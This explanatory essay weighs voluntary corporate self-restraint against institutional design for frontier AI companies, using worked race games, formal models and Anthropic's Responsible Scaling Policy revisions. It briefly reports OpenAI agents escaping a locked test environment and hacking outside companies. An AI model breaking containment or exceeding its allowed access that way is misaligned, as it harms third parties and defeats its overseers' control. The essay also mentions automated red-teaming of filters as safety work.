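# Corporate self-restraint and institutional design as ways to govern firms with dangerous technologies

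## The two approaches and how to compare them

Corporate self-restraint and institutional design are two ways to keep a company from causing serious harm with a technology it earns money from. Self-restraint is a limit that the company sets for itself and can lift on its own. Institutional design gives someone other than the company's managers the power to detect, block or penalise a breach of a limit, or changes how much the company gains from one. Both have a long history in industries such as chemicals and nuclear power. The current debate is mostly about artificial intelligence (AI), where a handful of companies are competing to build systems whose dangers they describe publicly.

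A waiting period can be either self-restraint or institutional design. Anthropic, an American AI developer, plans to try out a 14-day wait between finishing the training of an advanced model and using that model in research on its successors, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a Greek news report. This is self-restraint, because Anthropic chose the length of the wait and can drop it at any time. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also proposed that Congress write a wait of 60 to 90 days into law. That would be institutional design, because neither Anthropic nor any rival could shorten the wait alone. Other industries have long had such limits. Sanger (2026), in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*, notes that drug companies may not approve their own drugs and that Boeing may not certify its own planes.

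Anthropic is a frontier AI company, one that develops the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Most such companies have a safety framework, a published policy stating which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The response is usually a set of safeguards, measures that lower the chance of harm, such as a filter on dangerous requests or protection against model theft. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a research nonprofit that tests AI models, found twelve companies with a framework. Eight had set conditions under which they would halt development, and all twelve had provided for updating their framework.

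### What makes a technology dangerous in the relevant sense

A company that sells faulty ladders hurts its own customers, who can sue it, warn others and buy elsewhere. These remedies work badly when the possible harm is very large, when it falls mostly on people who never dealt with the company (what economists call an externality), and when the company understands the danger better than anyone else does. As an example of very large harm, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a law on frontier AI, sets the threshold for catastrophic risk at death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident.

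In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the legal economist Steven Shavell compared making companies pay after an accident with setting rules beforehand. He found that the choice depends on who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the whole harm, whether victims would sue, and what each system costs to run. Suppose a company with $5 billion in assets risks causing $50 billion of damage. It can lose at most a tenth of what others would lose. If victims would sue successfully only half the time, its expected payment falls to a twentieth of the damage. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof because it cannot pay the full damages a court could award, so the threat of damages does not fully deter it.

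Regulation has a different weakness, because the regulator knows less than the company and may set the rule too loose or too tight. Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, concluded that neither liability nor regulation alone brings risk down to the right level and that using both is generally better than using one. Self-restraint is attractive because it seems to avoid both problems. A company that knows the risk and cares about it needs neither a lawsuit nor an inspector, but only if it keeps caring when that becomes expensive.

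### The case for self-restraint

The people who build a system are best placed to know what it can do and which precautions fit it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that whether someone can misuse a model for a cyberattack depends on the safeguards its developers choose and how they test them. Outsiders who write rules early have to guess at both. Wildeford, in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, cites as a warning the American environmental review law, under which full reviews can take four or five years and have delayed clean energy projects that the law's supporters would want. But Wasil (2023), in *Voluntary commitments insufficient to end race to godlike AI*, objected that reliable tests for the most dangerous capabilities did not exist. If so, companies do not know enough about their systems either, even if they know more than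 regulators.

Companies can also act faster than legislatures. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies. By 30 July, its chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that the breach forced OpenAI to pause its own model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). By contrast, California's law requiring large developers to have a safety framework came two years after the first company published one in September 2023. But OpenAI paused after the break-in, so the episode is better evidence that companies can react quickly than that they can foresee problems.

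Good practices that one company adopts can also spread and become binding. Wildeford describes how airlines developed safety standards through their own associations, and how those standards later became the foundation of federal aviation rules. Voluntary practices can acquire legal force even without a statute, because a court deciding whether a company was negligent often looks at what comparable companies do. If most of the industry takes a precaution, skipping it can count against a company. California's legislators acknowledged the same sequence in AI when they found that the major developers had already made frameworks an industry best practice. They also found that not all developers were reporting consistently or sufficiently, and gave that as the reason for a mandate.

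Amodei believes responsible practices can also spread through the labour market. Zvi, a blogger who follows AI closely, quotes him in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* as saying that he asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them to join, and that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Zvi likes the mechanism but notes that someone who wants a job at Anthropic has an incentive to say what Anthropic hopes to hear. The only evidence that the mechanism works is Amodei's own account.

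*Industry Self-Governance and National Security*, an economic study of products with both civilian and weapons uses, reports that some manufacturers have set themselves stricter rules than official US policy. In the study's model, however, suppliers face legal liability if their products lead to a disaster, and the whole industry faces a regulatory backlash, so such restraint is partly a response to existing or expected law.

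### The case for institutional design

A company's voluntary promises depend on the people who make them, who may leave. Inflection, an AI start-up, was one of seven companies that made voluntary safety commitments to the White House in July 2023. When MIT Technology Review asked the signatories about their progress for *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What's changed?* (2024), Inflection's founder had left for Microsoft and the company declined to comment.

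Companies' interests also change. In 2018, after employees protested against a military contract, Google announced that it would no longer develop AI for weapons or surveillance. In 2025 it removed the pledge, citing competition and geopolitics. The change may have been justified, as Wildeford allows, but Google alone judged whether its reasons were good enough.

A promise that a company can withdraw constrains it only while keeping the promise requires little sacrifice. Freese (2026) observes in *A Safety Promise Is Not a Safety Mechanism* that voluntary restraint may work well while safety and commercial interest align, but is tested when keeping the promise means delaying a product or watching a competitor move ahead. Amodei has written of his belief that AI can be built safely that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop", as quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls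 for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). He may well mean it, but Anthropic would decide whether its belief had changed and would bear the commercial cost of stopping. Observers can therefore learn very little from years of kept promises in easy conditions, and learn more from cases where keeping a promise required a sacrifice.

A company's promise, even if perfectly kept, covers only that company, as Amodei concedes. InfoCom reports his view that a single company backing out of its voluntary commitments is enough to endanger the public, and Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) quotes him as writing that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law." An executive's request for limits on his own company is striking testimony, but he has a stake in the outcome. David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, called the plan regulatory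 capture, because large companies can absorb fixed compliance costs that small ones cannot.

Some critics care more about who makes the choices than about whether companies choose well. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should police itself at all, and objects to leaving so much power with Amodei. Just Security, a law and policy forum, welcomed Anthropic's restraint over a model called Mythos, but said people should be alarmed that a government had to rely on a company's goodwill. On this view, even when a chief executive decides well, the people exposed to the risk have had no part in the decision.

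Sources disagree about how much power outside institutions already have over AI companies. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), an AI governance study from April, held that no institution can compel a frontier company to modify, delay or withdraw a model. That now looks too strong. By late July, Fortune (2026) had reported that Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI delayed the full release of another after US officials judged its capabilities similar to those of Anthropic's models. The government could hold back a model, but it did so through a trade law that legislators had written for other purposes.

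### Why the line is not clean

Companies choose many of the constraints that later bind them, since founders write the charters and managers sign the contracts. In September 2026 the leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. Under it, each company must set up internal controls and a team to run them, hire an external auditor, and give oversight to an independent committee of its board. Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* praises the accord's flexibility, including each company's freedom to choose its auditor. It also notes an argument that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, could punish a company that breaks a public promise. If so, an outside body can enforce a voluntary pledge, whether or not the companies that signed it intended that.

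Government can also push companies to write rules for themselves. Legal scholars call this meta-regulation, or "regulation of self-regulation" (Coglianese 2020, *Regulatory Abdication in Practice*). *Meta-Regulation and Self-Regulation*, by Coglianese and Mendelson, treats it as a distinct alternative to detailed government commands. For example, California's AI law requires large developers to write and follow a framework but lets them set the danger thresholds themselves. American finance has another hybrid, in which an industry body makes binding rules for its members and the government can approve or modify them. Lawfare proposes copying this arrangement for AI.

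Companies also help shape the laws that bind them. Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, describes a leaked draft of a federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating. Under it, the government could halt the training of a model only if the Commerce Secretary personally approved a case, took it to a single federal court, proved an imminent risk, and showed that nothing less restrictive would work. The order would lapse after 45 days. Wiblin campaigns for tougher oversight, and his reading of the draft reflects that. Even so, conditions like these would give officials a legal power to stop training that they would seldom manage to use.

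The two approaches remain distinct on verification. *Beyond Training* (2026) rates twenty measures for governing AI systems in use under four institutional scenarios, and finds only three cases in which a scenario blocks a measure outright. All three involve verification under pure industry self-regulation, and verification means little without a trusted third party. The ratings are judgements rather than measurements, but the reasoning is hard to fault, since a company cannot independently verify its own conduct.

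### Ranking the devices and questioning them

Since the origin of a device settles so little, it is more useful to ask what undoing it would take.

| Device | What it takes to undo it |
|---|---|
| Published promise | Managers post a new version |
| Board structure | Directors or shareholders vote to change it |
| Contract | The other party agrees, or the company breaks it and pays |
| Insurance condition | The insurer waives it, or the company gives up the cover and whatever depends on having cover |
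| Statute | A legislature repeals or overrides it |

As an example of the top row, METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's framework since September 2023, five of them from February 2026 onwards. The count shows that Anthropic revises the policy routinely, but not whether the policy grew stricter or looser. The bottom row is not permanent either. According to Wiblin, the draft bill would have eliminated most of the main AI laws that California, Illinois and New York had passed.

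The ranking is also a poor guide to strength. A statute with a trivial fine may restrain a company less than a contract with a ruinous penalty. Four questions bring that out, and they apply to any device in the table:

1. Who can change the rule?
2. Who can see a breach?
3. Who can act on it?
4. What does a breach cost the company?

Anthropic can change its own 14-day wait. Its staff could see a breach, and perhaps so could the outside evaluators who, InfoCom reports, already have access inside the company. Only Anthropic's managers could order the research to stop. The consequence of a breach would be embarrassment, which is some deterrent, since Wiblin thinks AI companies are afraid of losing staff they need if those staff decide they are working for the bad guys. If the wait were set by statute, Congress would have the power to change it, but the drafting would determine who could see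 a breach, who could stop the research and what the consequences would be. A legal wait that nobody inspects, or that carries no penalty, could be weaker than a voluntary one that the company's own engineers watch closely.

### Policy on paper and safeguards in use

A company's written promises and the safeguards it uses, such as filters and limits on who can access an unreleased model, can change independently, so evidence that one has been loosened is not evidence that the other has. Anthropic weakened its written commitment to pause in February 2026, yet that autumn it delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve the model's alignment (its fit with what its developers intend) and its protection against theft. Just Security also cites reports that unauthorised users had gained access to Mythos, a kind of failure that can happen without any change to a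 written policy.

California's law requires a large developer to comply with its own framework but lets it rewrite that framework, provided that it publishes the new text and a justification within 30 days. A company could therefore lower its standard and remain in full compliance. This is one reason to take changes in wording seriously even when a company's practice has not changed, since outsiders can no longer hold it to the old text.

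The two kinds of evidence also differ in quality. Anyone can compare two versions of a published policy, but practice is mostly hidden, so researchers have to rely on what companies disclose. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scores companies on their public actions, so a company that took a precaution without disclosing it might get no credit. Even a precaution that a company has taken may achieve little. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford, who reviewed the signatories' answers for MIT Technology Review, wanted proof that their measures were having the desired effect, and he could not tell whether the companies would have taken the same steps without the commitments.

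## How competition wears down a sincere promise

A company that breaks a safety promise may never have meant it, or may have meant it and later found it too costly to keep. The second possibility matters more for the choice between self-restraint and institutional design, because if sincere promises also fail, finding more trustworthy executives will not be enough. A small game with invented numbers shows how a sincere promise can fail.

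### A game between two firms

Two firms compete in a market worth V, and each chooses to be careful or fast. If both make the same choice, they split the market equally. If only one is fast, it takes 70% and leaves its rival 30%. Each fast firm adds a 10% chance of an accident that would cost each firm 40 and the public 400. For simplicity, these chances are added together, so two fast firms create a 20% chance.

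With V = 100, two careful firms earn 50 each. If only one firm is fast, it earns 70 minus a tenth of 40, or 66, and its careful rival earns 30 minus the same 4, or 26. If both are fast, each earns 50 minus a fifth of 40, or 42.

| One firm's expected payoff at V = 100 | Rival is careful | Rival is fast |
|---|---|---|
| Firm is careful | 50 | 26 |
| Firm is fast | 66 | 42 |

A firm earns 16 more by being fast in either column, so a firm that looks only at its own payoff will be fast whatever its rival does. Both firms then earn 42 when they could have earned 50, and the public bears an expected loss of 80. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios applied the term to the leading AI companies in July 2026.

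The gain of 16 from being fast is 20% of the market minus an expected loss of 4, from a 10% chance of losing 40. For a market worth V, the gain is 0.2V − 4, which is 56 when V = 300.

Suppose the managers would give up as much as 20 to avoid endangering people. At V = 100 they stay careful, because being fast would gain them only 16. At V = 300 it would gain them 56, so they give way. The tipping point is V = 120. In the small market, managers willing to give up 20 behave just like managers willing to give up 200, so their conduct there doesn't show how they would act in a larger one. The loss that the two firms inflict on each other by racing stays at 8 each however large the market is, so the temptation grows while their shared interest in restraint does not. Long contracts for computing power can add to the pressure, since a firm with fixed payments to meet may not survive on 30% of the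 market.

A penalty for being fast works only if its size multiplied by the chance of detection exceeds the gain. If inspectors catch one breach in four, the penalty has to be above 64 in the small market and above 224 in the large one. If they catch one in ten, the penalty in the large market has to be above 560, nearly twice the market's total value, and probably neither firm could pay it. Conscience and penalties add up, so at V = 300 a conscience worth 20 lowers the expected penalty needed to keep a firm careful from just over 56 to just over 36. Damages owed to the public after an accident would work in much the same way, as long as the firm could pay them.

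### Formal models of a race

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled n teams competing to build the first true AI, which they assumed would be so powerful that later ones would not matter. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams.

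Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety level s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e, where e is the team's enmity. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. The two effects balance at s = μ/(en), so teams choose that level of safety, or full precautions if the figure is 1 or more. With μ = 1 and e = 1, two teams choose s = 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, it is 80%. If two teams halve their enmity to 0.5, they take full precautions and the chance of disaster falls to zero.

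If every team can see every other team's capability, the leading team sets its safety level equal to its capability lead over the second team, divided by enmity. With two teams and the same numbers as before, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%. Armstrong and colleagues call this result counter-intuitive. It depends on the structure of their model, in which each team chooses a safety level once and one team wins permanently. A team that learns its rival is close can reduce its safety level, but the rival cannot respond in a later round.

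Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, allow such answers and reach the opposite conclusion about secrecy. In their model, two firms continuously adjust their speed while safety research advances at a steady rate. Disaster is possible only when the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety, and it permanently ends both firms' profits. Only racing is stable when the risk is low, only mutual restraint is stable when it is high, and both are stable in between. Restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide their capabilities until they release a product, because a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival notices. AI companies release models every few months and watch each other closely, so Fudenberg and Koh's view of secrecy seems to fit them better, at least until one company gets far enough ahead to end the contest.

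Their result also exposes a weak point in the worked game, where an accident costs a firm 40 even after the market has tripled. Suppose an accident instead destroys everything both firms would have earned. Market size then no longer affects what a purely selfish firm does. It will be careful if each fast firm adds more than about a 29% chance of accident, and fast if each adds less. So fear for its own survival can restrain a company with no conscience, but only when the danger is very high. At the original 10%, being fast still gains a firm 13% of the market's value. That is 13 in the small market and 39 in the large one, so a conscience worth 20 again restrains the firm only in the small market.

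Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, studied how pledges backed by sanctions affect a race of this kind. Two teams race for a large prize over about 100 rounds. Precautions reduce a safe team's earnings in each round, and it moves at speed 1. An unsafe team avoids that loss and moves faster, at 1.5 in the main example, but may lose all its winnings in a disaster. Over time, teams in a population of 100 copy the strategies that have earned the most. When unsafe teams move at 1.5, teams choose safety on their own if the risk of disaster is above about 78%. Below about 33%, both teams do better by taking the risk. Between those figures, both would do better if they were both safe, but they drift into taking the risk.

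Han and colleagues compared punishing every unsafe team with punishing only teams that had pledged safety and then cheated. Punishment slows the offender, and a team that punishes its rival may slow down too. When blanket punishment slowed the offender a lot and the punisher little, it suppressed risk-taking even in low-risk races where both teams gained from taking risks. When it slowed both equally, unsafe conduct stayed common in races of intermediate risk. Voluntary pledges backed by sanctions reduced both problems, because teams that pledged were safe only towards others that also pledged. A team that refused therefore got no head start, and a team that pledged and cheated faced punishment. False pledgers survived when punishment was weak, and Han and colleagues conclude that sanctions are essential.

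The finding about over-regulation assumes that in a disaster the reckless team loses its winnings and nobody else is harmed, so whatever is better for both teams is also better for society. If a disaster also caused a public loss, like the 400 in the worked game, many of the races where the model shows that teams are better left alone would need restraint. The finding about sanctions does not depend on that assumption in the same way, and it applies more directly to corporate promises, which usually carry no penalty for being broken.

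### When the payoffs favour care

All of this assumes that speed pays. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, written when all three worked at OpenAI, agreed that competition could lead companies to underinvest in safety, but left open whether it would and how badly. They start from a general version of the game. Let p be the chance that the rival is careful, and let a, b, c and d be the firm's payoffs when both are careful, when it alone is careful, when it alone is fast, and when both are fast. Care is then the rational choice if

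p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d.

With the payoffs in the table above, the left side falls short by 16 whatever p is, so trusting the rival makes no difference. A modest change in the payoffs makes trust matter a great deal. Suppose a firm loses 20 in reputation if it alone is fast, because its rival has shown that care was possible, while nobody blames either firm if both are fast. The payoff from being fast alone is now 46, less than the 50 from mutual care. Each firm will then be careful if it is more than 80% sure that the other will be. Besides trust, Askell and colleagues list four things that help: larger gains from mutual care, smaller losses for a firm that is careful alone, smaller gains from cheating on a careful rival, and larger losses when everyone cheats.

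Repetition also helps, because a rival can retaliate. Suppose one firm cheats and the other responds by being fast in every later round. At V = 100, the cheater gains 16 once and then loses 8 per round, so two rounds of retaliation cancel the gain. At V = 300 it takes seven rounds, and a firm may expect the decisive contest to be over before then.

Speed may also be worth less than companies think. Askell and colleagues cite researchers who argue that later entrants often do better than the first, because they can build on the leader's research and know more about the market and the rules. If being fast brought no extra market share, the firm in the worked game would only lose 4 by it, and there would be no dilemma. Askell and colleagues say their paper analyzes pessimistic cases in which moving first has at least a moderate advantage.

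A careful firm can gain customers, staff and reputation, but each of these incentives has limits. Buyers will pay more for a safer product if they can tell that it is safer, but Askell and colleagues doubt that they can with complex AI systems. Buyers also have less reason to pay for the safety of strangers. Staff clearly do care about safety. Fortune reported in July 2026 that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including senior executives, had asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that became necessary. But signing required little sacrifice, and the signatories did not ask their own employers to slow down alone, so their request is much like one that people would make if they believed they were in a prisoner's dilemma.

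Askell and colleagues also consider why drug companies do not race to the bottom on safety, even though they gain a lot from reaching the market early. The explanation they find most plausible is that regulation, liability, industry rules and market pressure together have made unsafe products expensive for the companies that sell them. This is a fair objection to the idea that competition always destroys safety. But much of what protects patients here is institutional design, so the example is little evidence that a company would keep a promise under competition without it.

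In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a company that is far enough ahead takes full precautions, and one with a narrow lead takes few. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) looked for such behaviour in people by analysing the choices of 338 participants who played in pairs. In each round, a player chose safe or unsafe development. Unsafe development moved them one and a half steps instead of one and paid more immediately, but it raised their chance of a setback if they won or tied. The researchers had registered two main predictions in advance, and neither held up. Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% made no significant difference, and players' attitudes to risk did not predict their choices.

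In an exploratory analysis afterwards, the researchers found that players were substantially more likely to act unsafely after their opponent had done so. Players who were ahead tended to be safer, but this was statistically significant in one version of the full analysis (p = 0.048) and not in another (p = 0.113), so the experiment is weak support for the idea that being ahead makes players more cautious. In the worked game, a rival's last move should make no difference, because being fast pays 16 more whatever the rival does. People who react to that move are behaving more like the conditional cooperators that Askell and colleagues describe. However, the players were individuals risking their own winnings, with no shareholders and no public to harm.

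### The argument for staying at the front

If being careful makes a company fall behind its competitors, a company that worries about safety might do more good by keeping up. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gave research reasons for this. It said that the most serious problems might appear only in systems close to human ability, that some safety methods work only on large models, and that convincing evidence that large models are dangerous would probably have to come from large models. Anthropic also acknowledged that safety research could speed up the release of dangerous technology, and called the decision a balancing act.

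In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) hopes for a "race to the top", in which one company shows that it can build carefully and still succeed, and its rivals start to compete on safety. He argues that staying out of AI development would deprive people of its benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian powers. Axios found a similar fear among US companies and policymakers that slowing down alone would give China the lead. Yet Amodei accepts that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, and he now says that building carefully is not enough and that capabilities must advance more slowly.

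In the worked game, a firm that keeps up by moving fast adds an expected 40 to the public's losses. As a rough test, the argument holds only if the firm's research and example prevent more harm than that. Nobody has measured the harm added or the harm prevented for a real company.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, calculates outcomes for a hypothetical race between three labs, taking several inputs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates the engineering of new models to AI that outperforms top human experts, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common limit on the share of computing power each lab spends on making models more capable, they take 69 months and the chance falls to about 4%. If one lab adopts the slower pace alone, its rivals slow down only partway and the risk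 falls much less. This supports the claim that slowing down alone achieves little. But Gan also finds that each lab races harder as the number of labs grows, so a safety-minded company that joins the race makes it worse in that respect. The percentages follow from assumed inputs and are not forecasts.

Gan also tried to separate two reasons for racing, the prize for arriving first and each lab bearing only part of the risk it creates. Removing the prize before the other cause closed more than 90% of the gap in risk between racing and the common limit, or 69% when he assumed a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed. Averaging over the order of removal lowered these figures to 65% and 44%. Rivalry for the lead therefore accounts for a large part of the danger in his model, even for a lab that cares about the harm. He expects the White House accord of September 2026 not to slow anyone down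 because its audits leave the reward for speed unchanged.

Critics doubt that a careful company has to lead. Zvi argues that Anthropic draws others into the race towards more powerful systems, and that it could set an example just as well from second place, which he says Amodei admits. Karpf points out that when Amodei called for a slowdown, Anthropic was winning and preparing to go public. *What could be more topical on the EAF than the theory of change and ethics of Anthropic PBC?*, a post on an effective altruism forum, alleges that the company's leaders gave early investors and staff the impression that they would release only "second-best" models, then released models that advanced the frontier. This is weak evidence of a broken promise because it is one critic's account of private conversations.

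The point about second place seems to me the hardest to answer with Anthropic's own reasons, because the 2023 research case requires working with models near the frontier but not selling the most capable one.

A company has to pay for its computing, and being slightly behind may earn it much less than being ahead. How much less is an empirical question. The worked game sets this difference at 20% of the market, and its result depends on that figure.

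### Telling the explanations apart

These accounts predict different things about when a company's safeguards will weaken.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| The reward for speed has outgrown a fixed conscience | Companies with very different leaders drop costly safeguards as the market grows, and keep cheap ones |
| Companies cooperate on condition that others do | A company loosens its safeguards after a rival does, and tightens them again if the rival does |
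| Customers and staff reward care | A company that takes a costly public precaution gains sales or recruits, and precautions that protect only outsiders go first |
| A lead allows caution | Safeguards follow the distance to the nearest rival, whatever the size of the market |
| The company never meant its promise | Safeguards go as soon as they cost anything, even in a small market |

Timing alone will rarely show which explanation is right, because revenue, rivalry and the power of the models have all been growing together. Cases where they don't move together are more useful. For example, if a company's lead and its market both grow, the fourth explanation predicts more caution and the first predicts less. Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks in autumn 2026, when Karpf judged it to be winning, fits the fourth. But the delay also followed a summer of AI break-ins, which could have made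 every company more afraid of an accident, as in Fudenberg and Koh's high-risk case.

Comparing products within one company would avoid some of these problems. Suppose the same managers, in the same month, keep an expensive safeguard on a product that earns little and drop it from a similarly dangerous product that earns a lot. A change of character cannot explain the difference.

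## How written safety pledges have been loosened

Published policies are a good way to test these explanations, although the record is short. More companies joined the White House commitments after July 2023, and at a 2024 summit in Seoul companies promised to publish their own frameworks. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) found that seven of the twelve companies with a framework have published at least two versions. Anthropic's framework is the oldest and the most often revised, and until February 2026 it contained a widely cited promise to stop.

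### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It set out a rising series of AI Safety Levels, each with the protections that Anthropic thought necessary for models that dangerous. If its models were about to become too dangerous for its existing protections, Anthropic would "commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models". Scaling means training larger and more capable systems. Zvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* quotes the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger telling a sceptic that this commitment was in bold type on the second page. In May 2025, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

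Anthropic could get out of the promise in two ways. It could rewrite the policy, as it had said from the start that it would, or it could use a competitor clause. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, traces the clause's history. In 2023 the clause covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. In October 2024 Anthropic widened it to allow lower safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protections and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. The reasoning was that Anthropic would then add little to the existing danger. If it did so, Anthropic would also acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

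That made Anthropic's pause commitment conditional, at least in principle, on what its rivals did. But the condition was hard to meet, because Anthropic had to keep its own safeguards as long as it was unsure what its rivals were doing.

Anthropic also loosened smaller commitments before 2026. On the policy's web page, Anthropic (2026) lists where it fell short in the first year. It finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. Some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities, and tests in one area were not designed to establish the safety margin that the policy required. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk to safety at most. The next version allowed six months between rounds and dropped the numerical margin. Anthropic had technical reasons, including that the short deadline led its teams to test more often but less well.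 Still, it "extended" the deadline itself, whereas most regulated companies have to ask someone else for an extension.

The changelog to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) records two more changes in 2025. In March, Anthropic dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level by the time it had built models at the level below. Hubinger had cited what appears to be the same commitment as proof that the policy placed real constraints on the company. In May, Anthropic narrowed its security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders stealing a model. It argued that the danger at that safety level came mainly from large numbers of users getting round a model's filters, so theft by one of a few employees would add little to the risk.

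### What version 3.0 dropped, kept and added

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026 and replaced the previous version in full. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) said it wanted to reinforce what had worked and make its decisions more transparent. The policy itself gives another reason, similar to the game in the last section. If one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the most careless developers would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

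| Subject | Before 3.0 | From 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready | Anthropic pauses training or release | Anthropic publishes its reasons for going ahead |
| Security against theft by a state | A requirement for more dangerous future models | A recommendation to the whole industry |
| AI that automates AI research | Anthropic must make the case that it has reduced the risks to an acceptable level | Anthropic pursues a list of projects, and recommends such a case to the industry |
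| Existing protections against chemical and biological misuse | Required | Required, whatever rivals do |
| Effect of rivals' conduct | Anthropic may lower its safeguards if rivals have weaker ones | Anthropic raises its safeguards if rivals have strong ones, or if it has a clear lead |

The fourth row matters for judging the change. As Williams and Freund stress, Anthropic did not lower any safeguard it was already using. It still promises, unconditionally, to keep its filters on dangerous requests, its access controls and its existing security measures at least as strong as they were. The promises it withdrew were about future models, and would have been the expensive ones to keep. It now recommends stronger protections to the industry, but writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

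As the last row shows, Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards, which it could relax if rivals were careless, but under the new policy it starts from weaker ones and must add more in two cases. Both involve models that can automate or dramatically speed up AI research. In the first, Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. It will then delay development until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, and it will delay development until it can too.

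If instead Anthropic and one rival are level and the rival's safeguards are poor, neither case applies, and the policy does not oblige Anthropic to wait. The same is true if Anthropic cannot tell how far behind the rival is. Previously, Anthropic had to keep its safeguards in place when it was unsure about competitors, but now that uncertainty removes its duty to delay. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances too, and in April 2026 it clarified that it remains free to do so, though it would have that freedom without any policy.

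Anthropic also promises to catch up with any competitor that introduces a markedly better safeguard, provided it could do so at similar or lower cost. It would make a significant effort but would not necessarily hold back a model in the meantime. Williams and Freund welcome this promise as support for a race to the top. The promise should help good practices spread when they cost little.

Anthropic replaced the pause commitment with more disclosure. Every three to six months it publishes a Risk Report, which must explain why it believes the benefits of its models justify their dangers. The reports also cover models that Anthropic uses only internally, if it decides that they pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds than the models already covered. If Anthropic justifies going ahead largely because other companies' models are dangerous anyway, the report must be approved by both its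 board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the board. Outside review is required only when a report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research and Anthropic has cut so much from the public version that readers cannot judge the conclusions.

The other addition is the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of dated goals that Anthropic calls ambitious but achievable. They are "not hard commitments", but Anthropic promises to grade its progress in public. By April 2026 it had met the goal of launching several unusually ambitious security research projects. In October, according to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it completed another goal almost three months early. It had built an automated system to find ways round its filters on chemical and biological questions, and reported that the system matched or beat the outsiders it pays to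 find them. These are real results if Anthropic's account is right, and the goals were specific enough that a failure would have been visible. However, Anthropic chose the goals itself and judged whether it had met them.

Later versions both tightened and loosened the pledges. In April the Trust gained the power to request an outside review and to approve the reviewers. In July Anthropic stopped promising the full text of Risk Reports to all staff with ordinary clearance, because some of the material had become too sensitive to circulate widely. It now promises the full text to at least 200 employees and gives everyone else with ordinary clearance a lightly redacted version. Anthropic counts on its employees to object if the public version misleads, so letting fewer of them read the full text weakens that check a little.

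### Did Anthropic break its word?

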